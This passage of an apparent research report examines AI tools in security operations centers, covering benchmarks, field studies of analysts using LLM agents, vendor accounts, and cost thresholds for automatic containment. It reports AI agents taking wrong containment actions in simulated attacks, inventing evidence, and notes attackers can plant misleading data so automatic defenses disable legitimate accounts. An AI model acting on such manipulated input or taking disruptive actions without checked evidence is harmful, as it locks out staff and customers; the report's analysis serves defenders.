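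Real attacks also make up a far larger share of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH (18%) than in a SOC's queue. If the new design had the same error rates on the earlier example of 10 real alerts in 10,000, only about 8% of the alerts it flagged would be real.

In *SIR-Bench* (2026), which tests deeper investigation of incidents, an agent recognized 97.1% of real attacks and correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms. Its developers say human analysts typically recognize 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. This suggests the agent is at least competitive, but the human ranges come from general operational data, not from analysts who worked on the same cases.

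Forensic work, which reconstructs what an intruder did, is harder to test realistically. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) tests models on questions such as which computer the malware infected. Three of its scenarios contain between about 5,700 and 48,000 log entries, whereas a real incident can produce millions. The scenarios also come from public sources, so some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. The models tested include GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

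### Why a gain can shrink at work

Microsoft's copilot trial should not count as production evidence, although Ndichu and colleagues classify it that way. The participants worked in an environment that Microsoft had created for the experiment, with all the relevant data already in one product. Professionals had none of their usual tools, so the trial compared the copilot with an unfamiliar way of working. In the phishing trial, each email came with a folder of screenshots, links and cleaned attachments, so neither group's results include the time it takes to gather them.

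Participants also knew that each question had an answer. An analyst investigating a live alert may search for an hour and find that the logs needed to resolve it don't exist. An assistant that quickly explains a suspicious script doesn't help much when the logs are missing.

Handovers reduce the effect further. In the Toronto and Singapore example, 75 of the intruder's 88 minutes passed between the alert and the analyst's confirmation. Suppose the alert spent 55 of those minutes waiting for tier 1 and tier 2 analysts, who then worked on it for 20. An assistant that cuts the work by 45% saves 9 minutes, which reduces the intruder's time by about 10%, to 79 minutes. The benefit would be larger if the time saved on other alerts also shortened the queue, an effect that no trial with a fixed set of tasks can measure.

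Finally, mistakes in these trials couldn't disrupt real work, for example by locking a payroll clerk out on payday. Microsoft's phishing trial paid participants up to $85 for speed and accuracy and awarded four points for catching a malicious email but only one for correctly clearing a harmless one. Those incentives reflect the harm from a missed attack fairly well, but not the harm from a wrong containment. The risk of that harm could make analysts slower to act on an agent's verdict at work.

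Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, calls field experiments the gold standard and explains that Microsoft used laboratory trials partly because field experiments raise privacy and measurement problems. Laboratory trials can also underestimate a tool, since most participants were using it for the first time and today's models are much better than those of 2023. AI can very likely speed up many investigation tasks, and the newer results probably understate what current models can do.

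The trials don't show whether a SOC would still use the tool six months later. In Edelman and colleagues' trial, 97% of the professionals wanted to use the copilot again, but people can like a tool and be badly wrong about how much it helps. The novices estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only about 5 minutes longer. The measured difference was small partly because many people in the control group gave up early. Still, a SOC that decides whether to keep a tool by asking its analysts how much time it saves could overestimate the savings several-fold.

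## What happened when researchers followed AI tools into working security centers?

Analysts in three working SOCs readily used AI to explain evidence and write it up, but they usually made the decisions themselves. None of the studies of these analysts measured whether AI made their decisions more accurate. The studies still matter because field evidence is rare. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed tested a system in production or in the field.

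### A chatbot for commands and wording

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a managed detection and response company, and had volunteered to try the model. They used it through a company web page. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company policy banned analysts from pasting in confidential data.

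About 31% of the queries concerned commands, the typed instructions that appear in logs when a person or malware runs a program. Analysts would paste in a command and ask what it does. In another 22%, they asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, sometimes with just "make this better", and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns.

Most exchanges were very short. Singh and colleagues report that 41% of interactions were one-off, but that is a share of queries. They counted 1,813 queries in 532 multi-query conversations, which leaves 1,277 single queries. As a share of exchanges, 71% were a single question and answer, and 93% had three questions or fewer.

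Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as "is this malicious?". Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts prefer evidence to recommendations, and CSIRO (2025) repeats this in its announcement of the study. The setup could explain much of this result. GPT-4 could not see the surrounding logs, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict on an alert. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behavior and risks, so an analyst could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

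Use grew over the ten months. In July 2023, 18 analysts together sent the model fewer than ten queries a day. By February 2024, 25 analysts were sending more than 30. Singh and colleagues call this a shift to routine integration, but the growth came mainly from 11 people. One analyst sent about 600 queries, ten used the model moderately and the other 34 used it lightly. Even in the busiest month, active analysts averaged only one or two queries a day each.

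Thirteen analysts stopped using GPT-4 within two months. Nine showed no sign of frustration, so they may have had no further need for it. One stopped right after GPT-4 refused a request, and another after two wrong answers in a row. Two analysts who also ran into errors continued for months, which suggests that a bad answer matters less once someone has found a use for the tool.

Analysts used the AI informally, with eSentire's permission. They didn't need to connect it to the SOC's data, and a poor answer wasted perhaps a minute of an analyst's time. The study didn't measure speed or accuracy, so it can't show what the company gained.

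### Examples from the analysts' own work

Hahn and colleagues studied a SOC where analysts could not put alerts into ChatGPT. Two PhD researchers worked remotely with a multinational company's security team for six months in 2025. They watched for a month, then worked on alerts themselves, and built three tools with the analysts. The tools used Mistral 7B, a small language model that ran on the company's own infrastructure.

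One tool wrote searches for the company's SIEM, which had its own query language. The vendor's documentation did not cover the more advanced searches that analysts often needed. An analyst who could not write a good enough query in time had to contact the employee concerned and wait for an answer, according to *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (2026), an earlier paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues on the same placement.

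The first version of the query builder disrupted this work. For each request, it found the three most similar examples in its collection and gave them to the model as a guide. Nearly all the examples came from the vendor's website, but the researchers had written one about repeated failed logins, and queries that did not draw on it were noticeably worse. The tool also had no separate place for details from the alert, so it filled the search fields with generic or invented values. A search for an invented account finds nothing, so the analyst has to repair the query before learning anything about the alert. The vendor's own AI query builder had a similar weakness because the vendor could not see some of the company's logs.

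The researchers added a box for log entries and asked analysts for queries from their own investigations. Analysts were willing, but writing down steps they knew by habit was extra work, and they submitted few examples until the SOC director required them. Analysts then reported using the tool more often, and one said it seemed better than the vendor's.

Hahn and colleagues don't report how often the tool was used, and the box, the examples and new tutorials were all introduced during the same period, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. It is clearer that the tool needed local knowledge only the analysts had. They had time to write it down only after a manager decided this was part of their job.

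The asset discovery tool had a different problem. The researchers designed it to find computers whose monitoring software had stopped reporting, look up each computer's owner and draft an email about the problem. Analysts did this work by repeatedly querying the vendor's platform and matching the results against several internal databases. Pasting the data into a language model did not help much, because fetching the data was most of the job. To save time, the tool had to query those systems itself.

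The researchers' original proposal to the company's AI governance team covered only what was available on the server that hosted the model. Automatic access to other systems required a new proposal that explained how the company would prevent misuse. Discussions with the governance team did not lead to approval, so analysts used a slow, manual version instead. Hahn and colleagues report that the work was also delayed because the analysts involved were busy with two teams and because development lost momentum when messages replaced meetings.

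The governance team had approved a text generator, but the researchers were now asking for software that could query internal systems on its own. A company without a routine way to decide such requests will get little out of agents, however good the model is.

The third tool drafted explanations of what had caused an incident. The company wrote formal reports on causes only after serious incidents, so the researchers had few to work from. Even so, one newly hired analyst began using the tool regularly at the start of investigations to get an idea of how to proceed.

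### Screenshots as evidence

Banstola and colleagues built an agent in a university SOC. Unlike the asset tool, it had automatic access, but it could only read data. Two researchers worked in the SOC as tier 1 analysts for 14 months and gave experienced colleagues access to the agent for the last four. Between April 29 and July 31, 2026, six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those.

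In the first four weeks, analysts ran only three tickets through the agent. Its drafts gave the results of each search as text, for example that a reputation service had flagged an address. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand.

On May 28 the researchers added a feature that opened the source page in a browser after each lookup and took a screenshot. Over the next nine weeks, analysts ran 105 tickets through the agent and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the agent rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks of the deployment to 48% in the last four.

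A language model can invent a search result that looks real. The screenshots came from separate software, and the model could not produce images, so an analyst could confirm a result at a glance. Banstola and colleagues call this verifiability, meaning that an analyst can confirm information without redoing the work, and consider it the biggest influence on adoption. Analysts had also always put screenshots in their own reports.

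That conclusion is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the screenshots. The typical similarity between the agent's draft and the final report rose from 50% to 96.7%, but the first figure comes from just three tickets. The rise in use is more convincing, though analysts were also getting used to the agent, and the researchers were there to help them and improve it.

Analysts could also rewrite the agent's standing instructions to suit their own habits. The median similarity was 98.2% on the 55 tickets where they had done so and 69.8% on the 38 that used the original instructions. Some of that difference may come from the type of analyst who writes custom instructions, since use was voluntary and analysts chose which tickets to bring.

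A screenshot can confirm what a source contains, but not whether the source is relevant. One alert included a reference link about a type of malware. The agent looked up the malware and wrote its report as though the user's computer had it, although nothing connected the two. A screenshot of that lookup would still have been genuine. Analysts added at least one image of their own on 51 of the 108 tickets, so the agent's evidence often left out something they wanted to show.

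### What analysts kept and what they changed

Banstola and colleagues compared each draft the AI agent wrote with the report the analyst filed. Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets. They kept the verdict on 67% and the recommendation on 69%. When they removed a recommendation, they usually kept most of the investigation.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Recommendation removed |
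|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign came from a single rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which make a service on a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use tunnels to control computers they have broken into, but students also use them for their own projects. The analysts knew that tunnels were common on a university network, but the agent had no source for that fact, so it labeled each alert uncertain.

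A line in the agent's instructions could resolve such alerts, much as a note about scheduled backups would at another SOC. But it would also make it easier for an attacker to hide in a tunnel, and nobody independently confirmed that all 15 were harmless. The only invented evidence that the researchers found also concerned a tunnel. The agent reported a suspicious address that was not in the alert or any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

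The agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets, which the agent called malicious and the analyst closed as benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these, the malware link, a clear error by the agent. In four others, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so an analyst who wrote "benign" may have meant that there was nothing left to do. The 67% therefore measures agreement, not the accuracy of either the agent or the analysts.

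Analysts changed 36 of the agent's verdicts, making 34 of them less serious, but accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those 38 may all have been right, but no one independently rechecked them, and even a perfect score on a sample that small could not rule out an error rate of several percent. Banstola and colleagues take the edits as reassurance that analysts did not trust the agent too much. The edits do show that analysts questioned its alarms, but they give little evidence about how well analysts would catch an attack that the agent had dismissed. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts often missed such attacks.

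### How long can checking take?

An agent's draft saves time only if checking it is quicker than doing the work by hand. Suppose a ticket takes m minutes by hand, running the agent and checking its draft takes c minutes, and analysts end up redoing a share r of the tickets. The average ticket then takes c + rm minutes with the agent. That is less than m when

c < (1 − r) × m

Analysts rewrote 10 of the 108 drafts from scratch, so the rewrite rate, r, is about 9%. For a ticket that takes 20 minutes by hand, the agent saves time on average if running it and checking the draft takes less than about 18 minutes.

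| Time by hand | Share redone by hand | Limit for running and checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 9% | 18.1 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 26% | 14.8 minutes |
| 13 minutes | 9% | 11.8 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 9% | 7.3 minutes |

The 26% figure counts every draft less than 75% similar to the final report as redone. That is probably too harsh, since analysts could rewrite the text and still use the evidence. In practice, how long the job takes by hand matters more. An agent that takes several minutes to run can save time on a complicated ticket but lose time on a routine one.

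The 13-minute figure comes from a small test of an earlier version. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps in a Security Operations Center* (2026), Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou timed themselves handling eight real tickets, each both by hand and with the agent. They averaged 13.1 minutes by hand and 8.5 with the agent, a saving of 36%, which they describe as about 40%.

The researchers did each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and the second time they already knew much of the answer. The agent saved 56% of the time on the four tickets they had first done by hand, but only 4% on the four they had first done with the agent. Comparing only first attempts, which removes that advantage, tickets took 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, a saving of 37%. But that compares two different sets of four tickets, and the people timing the agent had built it.

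For the later deployment, Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. They had no record of how long the same analysts took without it, so they relied on estimates from interviews.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate by hand | Analyst's estimate of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | Half |
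| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

The measured times already include any rewriting, so they should be compared with the manual estimates, not with the limits above. They also include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger, but it could be smaller if analysts chose tickets that suited the agent. A5's estimates are hard to reconcile because they give a saving of ten minutes on a ticket that takes eight. The figures for A2 and A3 make a real saving likely, but the 30% to 50% range is less certain than it sounds.

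Saving ten minutes on each of the 108 tickets would total 18 hours. By then, two researchers had spent over a year in the SOC. Much of that time went into research that an ordinary deployment would not need, but a SOC that builds its own agent still has to use it on far more than 108 tickets to make up for the time spent building it.

The break-even rule also leaves out attacks that the check misses. Thurner and colleagues found that as practitioners delegate more to language models, they worry less about false positives and more about missed attacks.

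Suppose running the agent and checking its draft takes 8 minutes on a ticket that would otherwise take 20, and 9% of tickets have to be redone. The agent then saves about 10 minutes per ticket. If a missed attack creates 100 hours of extra work for the SOC, one additional miss in every 590 tickets would cancel the saving. A study of 108 tickets could easily contain no such miss, even if the agent caused them at twice that rate.

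### Companies that built their own agents

Some companies have put agents into daily use without outside researchers. The SIEM vendor Elastic reported in August 2026 that AI verdicts in its own security operations center were correct 92% of the time, up from 60%, after it gave the agents more context without switching models. The agents now read the investigation guide for the rule that raised the alert, information from the personnel system about the user's risk, and analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule over the past 30 days. Analysts clear most alerts with a single click.

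The university's agent lacked those past reasons for the Cloudflare tunnels. After analysts had closed a few such tickets as student projects, the agent could have cited them in its next draft. This method can also repeat analysts' mistakes, because a wrongly closed case becomes a reason to close the next one. If Elastic counts a verdict as correct when an analyst accepts it, single-click approvals could make the agents look more accurate than they are.

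Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (2025) describes a similar effort by the company's security engineers, who review alerts during on-call shifts. Their prototype was a 300-word prompt with access to the company's data. The engineers found some of its results excellent, but it sometimes jumped to "a convenient or spurious conclusion", as quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Streamlining security investigations with agents* (2025). They concluded that a prompt alone gave them too little control and replaced it with a team of agents in several roles. The on-call engineers now supervise investigations instead of gathering the evidence themselves.

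Databricks, which sells a data platform, uses 17 agents, each specializing in one source, to triage all its low-severity alerts. It says they saved more than 6,500 analyst hours in the first 30 days, a month's work for about 40 people. Few companies would assign 40 analysts to their least urgent alerts, so nobody would probably have worked many of these hours. If so, the agents' main benefit is examining alerts that would otherwise go unread. That could be more valuable than saving time, but it would not let Databricks reduce its staff or move 40 people to other work.

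All three accounts come from the companies themselves, and Elastic and Databricks sell the products they used. The accounts are still useful evidence that agents can become a regular part of security work. But these software companies have engineers who can build and repair such systems, and most organizations with a SOC don't.

### Would the tools last without the researchers?

The three field studies differ in how much outside help the tools needed.

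| Study | Tool | Access to the SOC's data | What seems to have brought it into use | Evidence that it would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | General chatbot | Only what analysts pasted in | Easy access and quick answers to small questions | Use was still growing after nine months, mostly among 11 analysts |
| Hahn and colleagues | Query builder, asset discovery and incident explanations | Supplied by analysts, with automatic access unapproved | Analysts' own examples, a trusted insider and the director's support | Two of three analysts still reported use after a month |
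| Banstola and colleagues | Investigation agent | Automatic and read-only | Screenshots, familiar reports and editable instructions | Nearly half of tickets went through it in the last four weeks, but there was no later follow-up |

The evidence of lasting use is strongest for the chatbot, probably because analysts could use it without anyone connecting a data source or maintaining a collection of examples. But with no data source connected, they had to gather all the evidence themselves.

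The multinational's tools depended on people as much as on software. A respected employee introduced the researchers to the team, and early on, mentioning that person's name was enough to get requests approved. When the researchers left, they put the code in the company's repository. That makes maintenance possible, but someone still has to fix the tools when the SIEM changes and add examples for new kinds of alert. The follow-up after a month came too soon to show whether anyone would do this. One analyst described using a tool only when needed, which is a good outcome for a query builder, but such occasional use could easily end if the tool stopped working.

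The university's agent was more deeply embedded in the work and may be more fragile. When the researchers took it offline for maintenance, the three main users valued it enough to ask when it would return, but they relied on the researchers to bring it back. Student analysts stay for only one or two years, and two of the six users left during the study. Their successors won't necessarily know why a colleague wrote a particular instruction or which of the agent's mistakes to look for. The SOC had also not officially approved the agent, so no one at the university had a formal duty to maintain it.

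A SOC could take over much of what the researchers did. An experienced analyst with one day a week to spend on it could collect useful queries, ask the governance team for access and notice that colleagues always attach screenshots. The analyst would need some programming skill, or an engineer to work with, and a manager willing to accept slower progress on the alert queue. Buying a product reduces the programming, but the SOC still has to supply local knowledge, as the vendor's query builder showed.

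None of the studies followed a tool long enough to see whether it stayed in use after a change of staff or a major change to the SOC's systems. CSIRO plans to extend the eSentire study with two years of data and a qualitative analysis of analysts' experiences. That should show whether the 11 regular users kept using the tool and whether many of the others started using it regularly.

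## When should defensive AI act without human approval?

Defensive AI should act without approval when a wrong action would do little harm and waiting could do much more. By that standard, it can isolate an employee's laptop on fairly weak evidence but needs much stronger evidence to isolate a production database. Microsoft's security software already isolates workstations and disables accounts automatically, so many organizations now have to decide which automatic actions to allow and within what limits.

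### What a wrong action costs

An agent can do more harm by isolating the wrong server, which can stop a business, than by searching the wrong logs, which wastes a little computing time. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for limiting the authority of autonomous defenses, describes a hypothetical agent that detects a mass renaming of files on an important application server. Because this is a common sign of ransomware, the agent cuts the server off from the network and ends users' sessions. But the renaming was part of an approved migration, and the agent has disrupted a service that customers use. The mistake resembles that of the language model that took nightly backups for data theft, although that model had no power to stop the backups.

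The table orders common actions roughly from the safest to automate to the riskiest.

| Action | Who suffers if it is wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs or look up an address | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Sign a user out | One person, for a few minutes | The user signs in again |
| Block an outside internet address | Anyone who needs that site or business partner | Remove the block |
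| Isolate a laptop | One person | Reconnect it |
| Disable an account | One person, or everyone who depends on that account | Enable it again |
| Isolate a production server | Staff and perhaps customers | Reconnect it, though lost sales and interrupted jobs remain |
| Reset a credential that other software uses | Possibly many services at once | Find and update every service that used it |

The order can change with the account or machine, since disabling the account that runs payroll on payday could do more harm than isolating a minor server. Some products therefore offer narrower actions. Microsoft can block a suspicious account's activity on protected computers without disabling the account, which lets some normal work continue.

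Even a reversible action becomes more disruptive the longer it lasts. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a design for autonomous defense, notes that lifting a restriction too early lets an attacker back in with the stolen credential, while keeping it indefinitely adds to the disruption. A SOC that lets software isolate laptops at night therefore needs someone to investigate and release them in the morning.

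### The threshold for acting

Suppose p is the probability that an attack is real, C is the cost of acting when there is no attack, and L is the extra loss from waiting when there is one. Acting costs (1 − p)C on average, and waiting costs pL. Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

This is a standard result in decision theory, and Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) examines how to apply such costs to machine-learning classifiers.

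Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work and support time, and waiting during a real attack costs $50,000. The threshold is then 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1%. If wrongly isolating a production database costs $200,000 and waiting costs $1,000,000, the threshold is 200,000 ÷ 1,200,000, or about 17%.

The classifier in the earlier example was right about only 9% of the alerts it flagged. Isolating the laptop after such an alert costs $455 on average, while waiting costs $4,500, so the software should act without approval. Isolating the database costs $182,000 on average, while waiting costs $90,000, so the software should wait for approval. Palmer reported that one respondent to Flashpoint's survey said "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". With these figures, that is true only of the database.

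The rule treats each decision separately, which understates the harm when a tool makes many mistakes. A help desk can handle one wrongly isolated laptop, but a hundred in a day would overwhelm it, and managers would probably turn the tool off.

It also assumes that isolation costs nothing when the attack is real. An isolated database stops serving customers whether or not the attack is real, and if the SOC pays C in both cases, the threshold becomes C ÷ L, or 20% for the database. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) reaches a similar figure using estimates from the attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. It puts the cost of containment at $15 million and multiplies an expected loss of $92.58 million by a 73.9% probability of exploitation. Dividing the containment cost by that product gives a threshold of about 22%. The 73.9% comes from a scale for rating software flaws, not from a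 record of how often such attacks succeed, so the 22% is only an illustration.

L is the damage done while the SOC waits for approval, not the total damage from the attack. If the intruder needs two days to reach anything valuable and an analyst will answer in half an hour, L is close to zero. The $1,000,000 in the database example assumes the attacker is certain to finish before an analyst answers. The next table shows how the threshold changes if that is less certain.

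| Chance that the attacker finishes first | Loss from waiting (L) | Threshold for isolating the database |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | 67% |
| 50% | $500,000 | 29% |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 17% |

As attacks get faster, waiting for human approval allows more damage, so the case for automatic action gets stronger even if the defender's AI is no more accurate than before. A SOC can offset some of that added damage by responding to approval requests faster. Paying an analyst to be on call overnight may be better than letting software shut down a database on an estimated 20% chance of an attack.

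### Confidence scores and restraint

The rule works only if the software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the alerts it scores at 20% turn out to be real. A system that classifies 99% of all alerts correctly might display "99%" next to a flag that has only a 9% chance of being real. A SOC that trusted the displayed figure would isolate the database and lose $92,000 more on average than if it had waited.

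Some models' confidence scores carry no information. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained small language models to triage alerts in a simulated company. The models gave every answer a confidence of 0.9. A SOC with a cutoff of 0.8 would therefore act on every "malicious" verdict, and with a cutoff of 0.95 it would never act.

A SOC can improve calibration by comparing past scores with what actually happened and adjusting them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) did this on a public set of network traffic. It treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an alert went to an analyst if it had at least a 9% chance of being an attack. In simulation, this missed far fewer attacks than using raw scores with a cutoff of 70%. But a lower cutoff would catch more attacks even with raw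 scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much calibration helped. The data would also be harder to collect in a SOC, which has few confirmed attacks to learn from.

A model can also identify an attack correctly and still act against the wrong targets. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) let four leading models isolate computers, block domains and reset users in simulated attacks where some of the evidence was meant to mislead them. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but each model also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of the 40 attacks it faced. The models took roughly half or more of their containment actions without first checking trustworthy evidence about the target.

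Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it contained the wrong thing in 45% of attacks, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 attacks, while Sonnet acted in only 25 and left the other 15 uncontained. Sonnet contained the wrong thing in 72% of the attacks in which it acted, so most of its advantage came from acting less often. Newer models have overtaken all four, and some may show more restraint, but a SOC can't infer this from how well they recognize attacks.

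Canale's simulation also compared human approval with automatic containment. When a person reviewed every alert, the defense contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the model isolated anything it called malicious with at least 80% confidence, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defense contained only 17 attacks. About two of the model's 16 daily actions were wrong, and one kind of mistake was isolating an engineer who was responding to an incident.

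The automatic policy let the model close any alert it classified as harmless, as well as isolate machines, so the drop from 32 to 17 does not necessarily count against automatic containment. Closing alerts allowed the model to dismiss real attacks, and a SOC can withhold that permission while still allowing isolation. The software could contain high-confidence detections and send everything else to analysts, which would keep much of the speed without losing those attacks. The reviewers' response times were also simulated, so the 28.7 minutes does not measure how quickly real analysts respond.

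### What security staff trust AI to decide

Bromiley asked the 536 respondents to the SANS AI Survey where they were confident in AI's security decisions without human interaction. They could choose any number of areas.

| Area | Share confident without human review |
|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% |
| Vulnerability prioritization | 40% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Alert triage or prioritization | 37% |
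| Confirming a real threat | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behavior | 29% |

Respondents trusted AI more to sort threats into types than to confirm that a threat is real. Bromiley suggests that AI is better at structured classification than at judgments that depend on context, which fits the examples of backups and migrations. Oddly, more respondents trusted AI with incident response than with confirming the threat it would respond to, perhaps because they had routine steps in mind, such as opening a ticket. The question didn't define how confident respondents had to be, and some may have left an area blank because their team doesn't use AI for it.

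Many of these teams have seen AI make mistakes. When SANS asked how often an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction over the past 12 months, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten, 13% said 11 to 20, and 9% said more than 20. SANS did not ask how often the teams used AI. Twenty bad leads in a year would be alarming for a team that consulted AI once a week, but would be an error rate of about 0.05% for a team that used it on 100 alerts a day.

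These answers don't show that AI is too unreliable to act. An error rate that is acceptable for advice can be far too high for containment, because an analyst who follows a bad lead may lose an hour, while software that acts on it might take down a server.

### Automatic containment in production

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud software, then contains the accounts or devices it concludes an attacker is using. In a case Microsoft described in August 2026, an employee at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC, opened a malicious file. Two detectors raised alerts at 9:23:20. The software decided to isolate the computer at 9:25:02 and finished at 9:25:28, 128 seconds after the alerts, without any action by an analyst. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity on the computer.

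The 128 seconds began at detection, and part of Microsoft's timeline says the employee opened the file before 9:22, so the attacker may have had longer. The case is also a success story that the vendor chose, and nobody can know how much damage the attacker would have done while an analyst investigated. Still, it shows automatic isolation working in a real company, with limits that fit the threshold rule well. The isolation applies only to workstations and expires after a set time, and staff can release a computer earlier.

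Microsoft says it maintains at least 99% confidence for containment actions, meaning that in production no more than about one in 100 should hit something harmless. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses. This standard is far stricter than the 1% threshold for the laptop, so the software probably leaves analysts many attacks that it could profitably contain. Microsoft has good reasons to be strict, since it doesn't know what each customer's computers are worth, and a faulty detector could isolate machines at thousands of companies at once. It runs new detectors in an audit mode before release, then introduces them gradually. Customers can undo any action and exclude particular accounts or devices, though Microsoft advises against exclusions.

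Microsoft was more cautious when the product was new. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, company representative Tamir warned that isolating machines by mistake would have "disrupted operations significantly", and the software did not act on key systems. It can now restrict critical machines too, using more specific blocks meant to keep them working.

Microsoft's results are impressive but hard to check. In 2023 Microsoft said the system had saved 91% of targeted devices from attempts to encrypt them. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Contained 120,000 & Saved 180,000 Devices From Cyberattack* reports that it contained 120,000 compromised accounts in six months. If 1% of those containments were mistakes, about 1,200 people would have wrongly lost access, or six or seven a day across all of Microsoft's customers. That would be a small harm compared with the benefit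 of stopping the other 118,800 intrusions, but neither the mistakes nor the stopped intrusions have been independently counted.

Fast containment also can't make up for late detection. In another attack that Microsoft investigated, the intruder's first malicious action exposed all the credentials in the company's central directory. The software later cut off an administrator account, but by then the intruder could already take over the whole network.

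### The risks of haste and of delay

People may stop checking AI long before anyone decides to let it act alone. A few practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues admitted that they don't always verify a language model's output. They blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and models' persuasive explanations of wrong answers. Some participants also thought that analysts feel less responsible for a decision they share with an AI. An organization can therefore require approval for every action and still have AI acting automatically in practice, with an added delay and an analyst's name on the decision.

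Analysts may also lose the ability to take over from the AI. One interviewee compared this to people forgetting how to read a paper map, and predicted a generation of analysts who could not work without language models. A respondent to Bromiley's survey said they treat AI as a "digital intern" because a team that never practices won't have the skills when the AI fails. These fears are plausible, but neither study measured anyone's skills. A SOC could measure them by having analysts investigate a few cases each week without seeing the AI's verdict, which would also reveal some of the AI's mistakes.

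Most of the practitioners wanted language models to lean toward false positives and leave the final check to people. That makes sense for a model that only advises, but if the SOC later lets the same model isolate servers, the extra false alarms will cause outages. The SOC should test the model again before giving it new permissions, however well it has performed as an adviser.

Attackers can exploit automatic action too, because they control some of the information the AI reads. They might make an attack look harmless, or make legitimate activity look like an attack so that the defense shuts it down. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from SANS researchers that, in certain conditions, an attacker could use automatic containment to disable all of an organization's user accounts. Limiting how many accounts the software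 can disable per hour would reduce that risk, even if nobody anticipated the attacker's method.

However, one analyst with more than 20 years' experience told Thurner and colleagues that delay is riskier than a mistake by the model. If software locks an account by accident, "it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst called automated actions too risky, and a SOC manager worried about isolating a critical server or blocking a business partner. The three may disagree less than it seems, because C is very different for an ordinary user's account than for a critical server. The first analyst is probably right about most accounts, though a day is a long time for a doctor or a payroll clerk to be locked out.

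### Who approves, and when

People can stay in control of defensive AI without approving each action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person approve a class of actions in advance, along with its limits. The software can then take those actions immediately if the organization can reverse them soon enough, and people audit them afterward. Any action outside the limits waits for approval.

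| Arrangement | What a person decides | Delay during an attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether to isolate this laptop now | Minutes or hours | The attack may finish first, or a busy analyst may approve without checking |
| Approval of a class of actions | Which laptops the software may isolate, on what evidence and for how long | Seconds | The limits may not cover an unusual situation, such as a migration |
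| Review afterward only | Whether the action was right | Seconds | The harm has already happened |

Approving a class of actions in advance lets people think carefully while they are not under attack. One SOC in Thurner and colleagues' study already requires at least two people to approve a response playbook before its release, and a similar check could apply to an AI's permissions. If an AI can take a database offline, the database's owner should help set the AI's limits, because the SOC may not know what an hour offline would cost. Reviewing the AI's actions afterward is also necessary, but it is a poor substitute for setting limits.

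Published proposals disagree about which actions AI should take without human approval. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) expects organizations to automate responses to well-understood threats but require approval for anything that restricts access. Taken strictly, this would require approval to suspend an ordinary user's account, which is one of the most useful actions to automate. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) gives an example policy that requires approval before containing medium-risk events. Such a system still has to account for the harm a mistaken response could do, since even a high-risk alert may involve a server that the business needs to keep running.

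Individual approval is still worthwhile for disruptive actions. Analysts in the university SOC readily questioned the agent's alarms, while those in Microsoft's phishing trial often missed attacks that the AI had supposedly dismissed. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a SOC will benefit more from having analysts approve containment than from having them approve closing alerts.

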